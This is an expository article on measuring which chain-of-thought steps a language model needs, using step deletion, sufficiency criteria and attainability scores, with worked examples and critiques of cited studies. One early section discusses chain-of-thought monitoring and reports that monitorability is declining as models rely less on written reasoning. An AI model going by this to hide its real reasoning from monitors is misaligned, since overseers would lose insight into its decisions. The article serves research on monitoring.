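# Removability as a Test of Which Reasoning Steps Are Necessary: Step Deletion, Sufficiency and Their Limits

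## Chains of thought, steps and what it means to delete one

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or chain, and call one unit of it, usually a sentence or a numbered item, a step. A chain can have more than a hundred steps, and some matter more to the answer than others. One way to find out which ones matter is to delete some steps from a finished chain, make the model answer from the rest, and check whether it still gives the required answer. If it does, the deleted steps were removable. This test is easy to run, but what the result shows about a step's importance depends on which other steps remained, how the model had to answer, and what counts as a step.

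### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the problem and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chain of thought is produced in the same way, so each intermediate result becomes input for everything that follows. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain to a scratchpad on which a person jots down the working of a hard maths problem.

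A model needs its chain of thought for long problems. As of 2025, nearly all leading models used the Transformer architecture, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Information in a late layer can get back to an early one only through a written token. A sufficiently long series of dependent calculations therefore has to pass through the text at some point, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the chain as a form of working memory.

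The first chains came from ordinary models whose users asked them to think step by step. Developers now also train reasoning models, which write at length before answering by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that such systems had become mainstream by early 2026. Their training rewards good final answers and largely does not reward the chain directly, so the chain improves only to the extent that it leads to rewarded answers. This reward gives no reason to expect that every sentence in the chain will be needed.

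### Why people want to know which steps matter

The most practical reason to identify unnecessary steps is to shorten the chain of thought. Every token takes computing time, and Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, suggest that a reliable detector of removable steps could be used to drop them while the model is still reasoning. Researchers who want to understand models can also use this information. Most of their methods examine a single pass through the network, which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, consider too fine-grained for a model that repeatedly takes its own output as input, and steps give them a larger unit to study.

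Developers also monitor AI systems by using one to read another's actions and reasoning text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. Among other measurements, they propose disturbing the chain and checking whether the output changes; a low rate of change could mean that the output depends little on the text. Deleting a step is one such disturbance, but it does not by itself show how faithful the chain is, meaning how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer.

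Leading models still reason in text, but they depend on it less than they did. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for its model GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain, and that monitoring through the chain will become harder as systems grow more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also says that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

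A model that can solve a problem without a chain will probably also solve it from almost any part of the chain, in which case deletion cannot distinguish one step from another. Nikankin and colleagues therefore kept only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without a chain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, finished a chain for 437 of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and 314 of those 437 passed the filter.

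### Cutting the chain into steps

A chain of thought is continuous text, so researchers have to decide where each step begins and ends. *TRACES* (2026) surveys the options and notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of a step. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most work splits the text at blank lines, which in practice means by paragraph. This rule is less robust when a model uses single line breaks or few breaks of any kind. Bogdan and colleagues prefer to split by sentence, reasoning that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. Nikankin and colleagues split both at blank lines and after any full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or line break.

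A blank line often doesn't mark a new thought. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports a check on 200 positions from each of two collections of chains, with three language models voting on whether the meaning shifted. It shifted across the blank line in 33.5% of cases in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% at comparison points inside a paragraph. So a paragraph rarely mixes two thoughts, but about two in three cuts at blank lines split a single thought. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), splitting 100 chains by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3.

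Some of these units are very short. In Nikankin and colleagues' data, "Let's analyze." and "So include." both count as steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) would exclude both because its protocol discards sentences shorter than 15 characters.

Another approach is to ask the model to number its steps. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) do this in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, and split the chain into sentences when the numbers are missing. Their chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 average 12.3 steps, compared with 86.7 for Nikankin and colleagues, who use the same model and problem set. Both prompting and segmentation contribute to the gap, but a "step" is clearly a different unit in the two papers, and the share of steps that can be removed varies with the rule used to divide the chain.

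### A small example

The following problem comes, slightly adapted, from Nikankin and colleagues. Chandler wants a bike that costs 500 dollars. Relatives give him 50, 35 and 15 dollars, and he earns 16 dollars a week from a paper route. In how many weeks can he buy the bike? A five-step chain for it might read:

1. 50 + 35 + 15 = 100
2. 500 − 100 = 400
3. 16w = 400, where w is the number of weeks
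4. w = 25
5. Check: 16 × 25 = 400

The chain DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for this problem is far wordier than the five-step version. It restates the question, works out the division, expresses doubt about the result, works it out again another way and ends with a recap. No model wrote the five-step version, so any deletion outcome given for it is an illustration, not a measurement.

### The deletion experiment

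The experimenter takes a finished chain, selects the steps to keep, and leaves them in their original order. The model then receives the problem, the kept steps, and a short phrase that forces an answer, in that order. For most of their models, Nikankin and colleagues use "So the answer is", followed by the opening of the box notation in which these models present final results. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they first insert the markers that end its reasoning and open its final reply. The experimenter then compares the model's answer with a reference.

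Studies differ in which answer they use as the reference. Nikankin and colleagues use the correct solution, while Chowdhury and Manocha use the answer the model gave after its full chain, right or wrong. If the full chain for the bike problem had ended in the wrong answer of 24 weeks, Chowdhury and Manocha would count a shortened chain that also led to 24 as a success, and Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a failure.

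If the experimenter deletes steps 4 and 5 of the example, the model receives the problem, the first three steps and the words "So the answer is", and must write a number next. Steps 4 and 5 are removable together if it writes 25, but not if it writes 20.

In this experiment, the model processes the shortened text from scratch, so it has no access to the deleted steps except for what later steps repeat. If step 2 is deleted, for example, its result of 400 still appears in step 3. The model also cannot write any further reasoning. If it could continue after step 3, it could write step 4 again, and deleting it would have no effect. The forcing phrase prevents this, so the network has to divide 400 by 16 internally as it produces the answer. A forced answer therefore measures what the model can work out from the remaining text without writing more reasoning, which may be less than it could work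 out by continuing.

Bogdan and colleagues interrupted chains of thought after every sentence, forced an answer 100 times at each point, and ran into a limit of this method. If the model reliably writes an indispensable sentence late in the chain, answers forced before that sentence will mostly be wrong, so they won't show what the earlier sentences contributed.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a simple version of the whole procedure. For a response of n sentences, the protocol removes each sentence in turn, then presents each sentence alone, and adds three runs with the sentences in random order. This takes 2n + 3 runs, or 15 for a typical response of six sentences.

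Chowdhury and Manocha describe their aim as "behavioral rather than mechanistic". They ask which written steps the model needs as context to give its answer, and do not claim that deleting text reveals the model's exact internal computation.

### Sampling, perplexity and activations

The software can always choose the most probable next token. This is called deterministic, or greedy, decoding, and it produces the same text on every run. (It is unrelated to greedy deletion, a way of removing steps one after another.) The software can also sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so that answers vary from run to run. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling pick the most probable token more often. Nikankin and colleagues generate each chain deterministically and then sample five forced answers at a temperature of 0.6. A shortened chain's score is the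 number of correct answers, from 0 to 5, so a single lucky or unlucky draw matters less.

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a given text. For a text of N tokens to which the model assigns the probabilities p₁, …, p_N, each computed from everything before that token, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ).

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have a geometric mean of 0.25 and hence a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. In deletion experiments, perplexity can show whether the model might plausibly have written the shortened chain for that problem.

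Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute as it processes text. Each token has its own list of them at every layer, so a step of S tokens in a model with L layers and lists of length d has S × L × d activations. These activations depend only on the step itself and the text before it. Nikankin and colleagues train small classifiers on them to predict whether a step is removable.

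### Truncated and corrupted chains in 2023

Experiments that interfere with a finished chain of thought predate today's reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains for each question. These chains averaged four sentences, compared with 144 for those Bogdan and colleagues examined two years later, which came from a reasoning model working on hard mathematics problems.

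In one experiment, Lanham and colleagues cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, starting with no chain, and asked the model for its most likely answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easier of the two school sets with or without a chain, so it had little need for the reasoning there.

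However, a chain of thought can change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service examination, the chain changed answers more than on any other task except AQuA, but accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

In a second experiment, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population do. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as under truncation. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. Rewording the chains made little difference on almost all tasks. The benefit of a chain thus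 seemed to come from its content rather than from extra computing time or exact phrasing.

Truncation removes everything after a given point. It can show where in a chain the answer stops changing, but it cannot separate the contributions of the steps before that point. To test whether the bike problem still needs the sum of the gifts once the chain states the remaining 400 dollars, one has to delete step 1 and keep step 2.

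## Deleting one step at a time, and why redundancy defeats the test

The simplest deletion experiment removes one step, keeps all the others and forces an answer. The experimenter then puts the step back and repeats the process for each remaining step. A step's leave-one-out necessity is how much deleting it harms the answer. If the answer changes, the step mattered, but it may also have mattered if the answer stays the same, because other steps may have supplied the same information.

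### Two scores for one deletion

The simpler score is a yes or no: either the answer changes or it doesn't. It works even with commercial models that return nothing but text. An experimenter who can also read the model's probabilities can measure how far a deletion weakened the answer. Chowdhury and Manocha define this score for step t as

Δ_t = loss(chain without step t) − loss(full chain).

They suggest defining the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its full-chain answer, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. Suppose the model gives 25 a probability of 0.96 after the full chain for the bike problem, and 0.48 after the chain without step 2. Then Δ_2 = ln(0.96 / 0.48) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The model still answers 25 as long as no other number is more probable, so the deletion counts as harmless under the yes-or-no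 score. A negative Δ_t means that the deletion made the answer more probable.

To compare steps within a chain, Chowdhury and Manocha set negative scores to zero and divide each score by the total. The resulting shares measure how the harm from deletion is distributed over the steps, but not how much harm there was. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 give the same shares as scores of 2, 1 and 1, although in the first case no deletion did any real damage.

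### A restated step

The chain that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote for the bike problem works out that 500 minus 100 is 400, and then adds in a new sentence that Chandler still needs 400 dollars. A short chain with the same repetition, cut off before the division, might read:

- A: 50 + 35 + 15 = 100
- B: 500 − 100 = 400
- C: So he still needs 400 dollars.

Suppose the model can divide 400 by 16 without writing anything down, but cannot do the subtraction and the division together. Forced answers might then look like this, with probabilities invented for illustration.

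| Deleted | Forced answer | Probability of 25 | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 25 | 0.90 | – |
| A | 25 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B | 25 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| C | 25 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| B and C | 20 | 0.09 | 2.30 |

A leave-one-out experiment does not test the last row. It gives all three steps a score of about zero, but dropping both B and C because of these scores would lose the answer.

The same thing happens whenever a chain supports its answer in two separate ways. A selection of steps is sufficient if the model still gives the required answer from those steps alone. If adding steps to a sufficient selection never makes it insufficient, then a step can be necessary on its own only if every sufficient selection contains it, because deleting any other step leaves at least one sufficient selection intact. So if a chain contains two sufficient selections with no step in common, every step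 has a necessity of zero, even if the model could not solve the problem without the chain.

Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge that duplicate or interchangeable steps may each score low even if together they support the answer. They therefore read Δ_t as the support that a step alone provides, and combine it with tests on whole subsets.

This kind of repetition is common in real chains and need not be word for word. In the full chain for the bike problem, the number 25 appears in nine sentences. Some of those sentences belong to a second calculation, in which the model checks its first result by splitting 400 into ten sixteens and fifteen sixteens.

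### Two fires and one house

Leave-one-out necessity is the legal "but for" test applied to a reasoning step, and the test has the same difficulty in law. It asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American criminal and tort law. Suppose two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Either fire would have destroyed the house without the other, so by the "but for" test neither caused the loss. The law uniformly rejects that conclusion. Cases in which each of several causes would have been enough alone are known as overdetermination.

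The best-known repair is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and Honoré first described it, and Wright developed it in detail in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and later work. As Halpern (2014) states the test in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, an event A is a cause of B if there is a set S of events that all occurred, including A, such that S is sufficient for B but S without A is not. Each fire counts as a cause, because the set containing only that fire is sufficient and the empty set is not.

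Steps B and C of the bike chain pass for the same reason. Either one is enough for the answer, and with neither the model fails. Step A does not pass, because no selection of steps gives the right answer with A and the wrong one without it. But this result concerns only the forced answer, and the model may well have needed the 100 in step A to write the 400 in step B. Deletion cannot detect that kind of dependence because it leaves the later text unchanged. Wright's fuller definition also counts such indirect causes. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), that definition traces the relation along a sequence of events, each a direct cause of the next.

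Wright also distinguishes strong from weak necessity. An event is strongly necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it. It is weakly necessary if some sufficient set needs it, even if other sufficient sets exist. Leave-one-out deletion detects only strong necessity, and a step that the chain restates elsewhere is only weakly necessary. To detect weak necessity, the experimenter has to test subsets of the chain, removing the duplicates first and then checking whether the step matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes cases with three factors, any two of which are sufficient. If three steps are related in this way, deleting any one leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting any two changes it.

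In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure called the degree of responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that event. In an election won 11–0, five other votes have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter for the winner has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each has a responsibility of 1. Step B of the bike chain has a responsibility of 1/2, because the answer depends on it once C is gone. If k steps each state a fact that is enough for the answer, each has a responsibility of 1/k, even though its leave-one-out necessity is zero for every k above 1.

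Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In a deletion experiment, the experimenter defines it by fixing the forcing phrase and the number of correct answers that count as success. Another of Halpern's examples is harder to answer: Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set for her death, although the shot killed her. Similarly, a model might take the 400 from step B and ignore step C, and C would still pass a subset test. Such tests find the steps that could have supported the answer, which may include some that the model did not use.

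### Four ways to disturb one step

Nikankin and colleagues ran the single-step experiment on chains from five reasoning models and two collections of mathematics problems. They disturbed one step, left the rest of the chain as it was, and measured whether the model still reached the correct answer. They did this in four ways:

- **Deletion.** They removed the step.
- **Filler.** They replaced the step with repetitions of "Let me think...", padded with dots to the original number of tokens. This keeps the length of the chain and removes the content.
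- **Paraphrase.** Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, reworded the step without changing its meaning.
- **Context-averaged activations.** They placed the step at random points in ten other chains, recorded the activations it produced there, and put the average in place of the original activations. This blurs whatever the step's activations had taken from the reasoning before it.

In the vast majority of cases, none of these interventions meaningfully affected sufficiency, and their results were highly correlated. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps even after they disturb an important one. They give no percentages for this finding, so the number of exceptions is unclear.

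Nikankin and colleagues' choice of problems supports this explanation. A model that ignored its chain would also give the same answer after any single deletion, but they kept only problems that the model mostly got wrong without a chain. On those problems, the chain as a whole made the difference between failure and success, but almost no single step did, as in the example of the two fires. The paraphrases add little support, since a reworded step still carries its information and should leave the answer unchanged whether or not the chain is redundant.

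Nikankin and colleagues also looked for effects too small to change an answer, by measuring how much the activations of later steps changed. Deletion and filler generally changed them more than paraphrase or averaging did. But these differences were not concentrated in particular kinds of step, so they could not be used to sort steps by function. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that one step is often too small a unit to test, and then deleted many steps at once.

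### The reasoning rigidity study

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty also found that most single deletions change nothing, but they drew a different conclusion. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, among them judging whether a short review is positive or negative, school mathematics, and medical examination questions. Their 2n + 3 runs per response yield two main figures. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer alone. They combine the two as

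score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If two of six sentences change the answer when deleted and one of the six recovers it alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. A score near 1 requires that almost every sentence is necessary and almost none is enough by itself. On the reviews and the mathematics, scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.869, with several in between:

| Model | Task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
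|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.869 |
| o4-mini | mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.860 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | mathematics | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.861 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mathematics | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.345 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | reviews | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |

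Basu and Chakraborty then compared each model's accuracy with and without a chain, and gave each combination of model and task one of three labels. Reasoning is "genuine" if the chain adds more than 20 percentage points of accuracy and necessity is above 20%. It is "scaffolding" if the chain adds that much but necessity is 20% or lower, and "decorative" if both are low. Seven combinations were genuine, six were scaffolding and nine were decorative. No combination had high necessity without a gain in accuracy.

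Some of the high figures are implausible as measures of reasoning. When o4-mini was given a single sentence of its own reasoning, the prompt also contained the whole review. With only two possible verdicts, guessing would have recovered the original one about half the time, yet o4-mini did so in 1.6% of cases. If the software counted empty or unreadable replies as different answers, they would produce both this figure and the necessity of 88.3%. The study had already corrected a similar error. The software that extracted news topics at first picked up category names mentioned in passing, and fixing this lowered Claude Opus's necessity on that task from 73% to 3.5%.

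The accuracy figures without a chain raise the same suspicion. When asked for only a verdict on a review, Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0–1%, again far below chance. The replies probably contained no verdict that the software could read, since even a model that cannot tell good reviews from bad ones would be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty, who tried three prompt formats, concluded instead that these models cannot answer without writing out their reasoning.

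Unreadable replies raise measured necessity, so they cannot explain the low figures. The paper's main claim, that most leading models produce decorative reasoning, rests on those low figures.

### Decoration or redundancy

For the review task, good support for the claim comes from removing the whole chain at once, not from deleting single steps. Writing a chain changed DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by −1 point, Claude Opus's by −5 and GPT-OSS-120B's by +6. These models could judge a review without written reasoning, so low necessity is expected.

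Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on mathematics without a chain and 96% with one, while only 1.4% of its sentences were individually necessary. Basu and Chakraborty infer that the chain acts as scaffolding, meaning that its structure helps and its content does not. But a chain that repeats its intermediate results would give the same numbers. An older experiment by Lanham and colleagues, in which rows of dots did not improve accuracy, also counts against the idea that structure alone is enough. The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Kimi-K2.5 recovered its answer from a single sentence 90.9% of the time, although it supposedly could not solve these problems without a full chain. Either the 2% is too low, or the model reasoned further before it answered the probes, in which case it could have rebuilt whatever the experimenters deleted.

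The paper opens with a medical example of how redundancy can arise. Step 3 of an eleven-step chain notes a raised count of one type of white blood cell, and step 11 names the diagnosis and the answer option. If only step 3 is deleted, the model can copy the answer from step 11. Across 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer less than 2% of the time. That figure would be just as low for a model that used the blood count to reach its diagnosis and then wrote the diagnosis down.

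Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection and try to rule out redundancy with a bound. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would then imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

The argument fails because their inequality sets only an upper limit on k. A necessity of 0.1% is compatible with any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since a deletion that breaks one leaves the other intact and the answer does not change. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does fall as 1/k when a fact appears k times, but leave-one-out deletion does not measure it. The bound is informative only when necessity is high, since a truly high necessity would show that there is little redundancy.

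In a further experiment, Basu and Chakraborty varied the task, writing 100 examples of each of four kinds: reviews with one telling word, reviews with conflicting signals, classification by three independent features, and arithmetic with three or four chained operations. When the reviews had conflicting signals instead of one telling word, necessity rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that conflicting signals consistently produce the highest necessity in these three models, but GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on feature classification (35%) and arithmetic (43%). MiniMax-M2.5 stayed between 66% and 100% on all four tasks, though its failures on the two-way review task make those values doubtful.

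The shifts show that even for one model, necessity depends heavily on the material. A sentence about terrible acting can decide the verdict when another sentence praises the story, whereas several sentences about the same revealing word can replace one another.

The arithmetic result is also consistent with redundancy. Each operation needs the result of the one before, so none can be skipped, yet Claude Opus's necessity was only 7%. A written chain usually repeats each result in the next line, as step 3 of the bike problem does with the 400 from step 2, and the last line often contains the answer. To find out whether the model relied on an intermediate result, an experimenter has to remove every sentence that repeats it or makes it unnecessary. Another option, used by a measure called the True-Thinking Score, is to disturb the surrounding steps as well.

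## When a subset of steps is sufficient

An experimenter who removes many steps at once has to judge whether the remaining steps are sufficient. Steps kept in their original order form a sufficient subsequence if the model still gives the required answer from them. This definition doesn't specify which answer is required or how reliably the model must give it.

### Three criteria

The required answer can be the true one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, base this choice on the probability of sufficiency, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined for causes in general. For a chain S and a problem whose correct answer is y, it is

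PS = P(the answer with S is y | the answer without S was not y).

This is the probability that inserting the chain would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. A chain therefore gets no credit on a problem the model solves without it. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues simplify this by setting PS to 1 if the chain leads to the correct answer and 0 if it does not, whatever the model would have answered without the chain.

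Under the own-answer criterion of Chowdhury and Manocha, a subset of steps is sufficient if it leads to the same answer as the full chain. The criterion needs no list of solutions, and the full chain always meets it.

They add a further criterion for models whose probabilities they can read. The distribution criterion limits how far a deletion may shift those probabilities by requiring

D(p_S, p_full) ≤ ε,

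where p_S and p_full are the probabilities of the candidate answers after the shortened and the full chain, and ε is a tolerance. For D they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p_S(y) · ln( p_S(y) / p_full(y) ),

summed over the candidate answers y. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The criteria disagree most when the chain is wrong. Suppose a model handles the bike problem correctly up to 16w = 400, then writes "w = 24" as step 4 and "So he needs 24 weeks" as step 5. The table below gives invented probabilities for the forced answers. The last three columns show whether each selection is sufficient under each criterion, with a tolerance of 0.10.

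| Steps kept | P(24) | P(25) | P(other) | True answer | Own answer | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.04 | yes | no | no |
| 3, 4 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | no | yes | no |
| 4, 5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | no | yes | yes |

Given only steps 1 to 3, the model does the division correctly itself and reaches the true answer, which it does not reach when given the whole chain. Under the true-answer criterion, adding steps to a sufficient subset can therefore make it insufficient, at least when an added step contains a mistake.

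With steps 3 and 4, the model's input contains the equation next to its wrong solution. The model still answers 24, but with much lower confidence, and the divergence of 0.35 is well above the tolerance.

Chowdhury and Manocha describe the distribution criterion as the stricter one, and in their data it required keeping more steps. The share that had to stay rose from 54% under the own-answer criterion to 61% at a tolerance of 0.10 and 66% at 0.05. However, a deletion can meet the distribution criterion and still change the answer, so an experimenter who wants to preserve both the answer and the distribution has to check both. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to 24 and 0.49 to 25 after the full chain, a deletion that swaps the two probabilities changes the answer with a divergence of less than 0.001.

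The right criterion depends on the purpose. Yu and colleagues want short, correct chains for training other models, so they have no use for a selection of steps that preserves the wrong answer 24. Someone who wants to know which steps led the model to 24 needs that selection, and a study restricted to correct answers would exclude it.

In real data, too, models can agree more often without being right more often. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models the same chain and measured their accuracy and how often they agreed with one another. On a set of medical calculations, sharing a chain raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Pal and colleagues also trained a small DeepSeek model further on these calculations. When the five models were given its chains, they agreed 11%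 of the time before the training and 39% after it, while their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

### Four correct answers out of five

Nikankin and colleagues apply the true-answer criterion to their five forced answers. The score of a selection T is

sufficiency(T) = (number of correct answers) / 5.

A selection of steps counts as sufficient if it scores at least 0.8. Only 0.8 and 1.0 were considered as thresholds, because the aim was to find chains from which the model answers with high confidence. The lower threshold was chosen to tolerate an occasional sampling error, but a selection that scores near it can pass on one run and fail on the next.

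The reason for counting sampled answers instead of reading off a probability is that a mathematical answer can take several forms. For example, −10 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ∈ [−10, 1] are equivalent, but the model assigns each its own probability, so the probability of either one understates how likely the model is to be right. The software therefore lets the model finish its answer and then applies rules to match equivalent expressions. The distribution criterion has the same difficulty. It is easy to apply to a question with four options, but in algebra someone first has to list the candidate answers and group the equivalent ones.

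### Selections that only state the answer

If the chain for the bike problem contains the sentence "The answer is 25", that sentence is sufficient by itself, because the model only has to copy the number. A search for the smallest sufficient subset would tend to pick this sentence, which doesn't show how the model got to 25.

Copying seems to explain many correct forced answers. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, had three stronger models write chains and four weaker models read them. They cut each chain into ten parts and gave the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on, forcing an answer each time. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of the readers' first correct answers came no earlier than the part in which the correct answer first appeared. (This figure covers cases in which the writer was right and the reader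 was right at least once.)

The part that first states the answer usually also contains the calculation leading up to it, so ten cuts cannot fully separate copying a result from finishing the last calculation. But the results with chains from one of the writers favour copying. The readers' own accuracy on AIME ranged from 16% to 46%, yet their success rates rose almost together as the chain grew. If they had been finishing calculations, the better readers should have succeeded earlier.

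The pattern was weaker on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the answer appeared in the chain, probably because the readers already knew some of the material. On logic puzzles whose solution is a table of entries, 40.1% came before the complete solution had appeared. But by the first correct answer, the chain already contained 82.8% of the entries on average.

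Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that the sentences stating an answer contribute little to accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They put finished chains of thought into a model's prompt and deleted every sentence that declared an answer, which removed 3% to 11% of the words. For the pair of models they report on, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 58.3% without a chain and 84.3% with one. Deleting the answer sentences made no statistically detectable difference on MMLU-Pro or on medical examination questions, and it changed accuracy on LogiQA by only about half a percentage point. When Wang and Wei cut progressively more from the end of the chain, accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing once the conclusion was gone.

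This does not contradict the AIME result. A declaration can be sufficient on its own and still be removable from the full chain, because the remaining steps may also be sufficient without it. Multiple-choice questions also make declarations easier to replace, because the options are in the prompt and the model only has to pick one.

### Attainability

To exclude selections that merely state the answer, Nikankin and colleagues add a second score. Attainability measures how probable the model finds a selection T, given the problem:

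attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full chain)).

PPL is the perplexity of a text that follows the problem. The bare answer is the forcing phrase followed immediately by the correct solution, which should have high perplexity if the problem is hard. The full chain scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. A selection must reach 0.8, the same threshold as for sufficiency.

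Suppose the full chain has a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 9.5. A selection with a perplexity of 2.5 scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and passes. A selection with a perplexity of 3.5 scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 and fails. The highest perplexity that still passes is 3.1.

This limit depends on the problem. If the bare answer had a perplexity of 41.5, the limit would be 9.5, and a selection that would count as very unnatural in the first problem would pass. A selection that is more probable under the model than the full chain scores above 1, although Nikankin and colleagues describe the scores as normalised to between 0 and 1.

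A more serious weakness is that perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text. In a selection of 100 tokens, 99 might be as predictable as the full chain, while the last is the correct number, stated without derivation, to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. The perplexity of the whole selection is then only 1.6, and its attainability is 0.99. The score is low for a selection that consists only of the answer, but it can be high when the answer appears among ordinary sentences. Attainability therefore cannot replace removing the steps that state the answer.

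Nikankin and colleagues tested attainability thresholds of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 on MATH-500. They ruled out values below 0.6 because these led to degenerate outputs. The results hardly changed between 0.6 and 0.9, and they chose the middle value. At 0.99, more steps had to stay, some only because the text without them would have been unusual for the model. Between 0.6 and 0.9, therefore, most deletions probably depend on sufficiency, and attainability blocks relatively few.

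### Preparing the chains

Before searching a chain for its core, Nikankin and colleagues narrow down the material in several stages, first keeping only problems that the model mostly gets wrong without a chain and right with one. This filter restores the condition in Pearl's formula that Yu and colleagues drop.

Without such a filter, the smallest sufficient selection may contain no steps at all. In one worked example from Chowdhury and Manocha, the question is whether a person would need a passport to fly from New York to Paris. Almost any current model answers yes from the question alone, so the empty selection is sufficient, but the example lists three of the six steps as the core.

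Next, Nikankin and colleagues remove shortcut steps. A step is a shortcut if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- The model gives the correct answer in at least four of five attempts when this step is all that remains of the chain.
- The step contains the correct answer in the box notation for final results.
- The step contains a phrase that begins with a word such as "So", "Thus" or "The", includes "answer" or "result", and gives a value.

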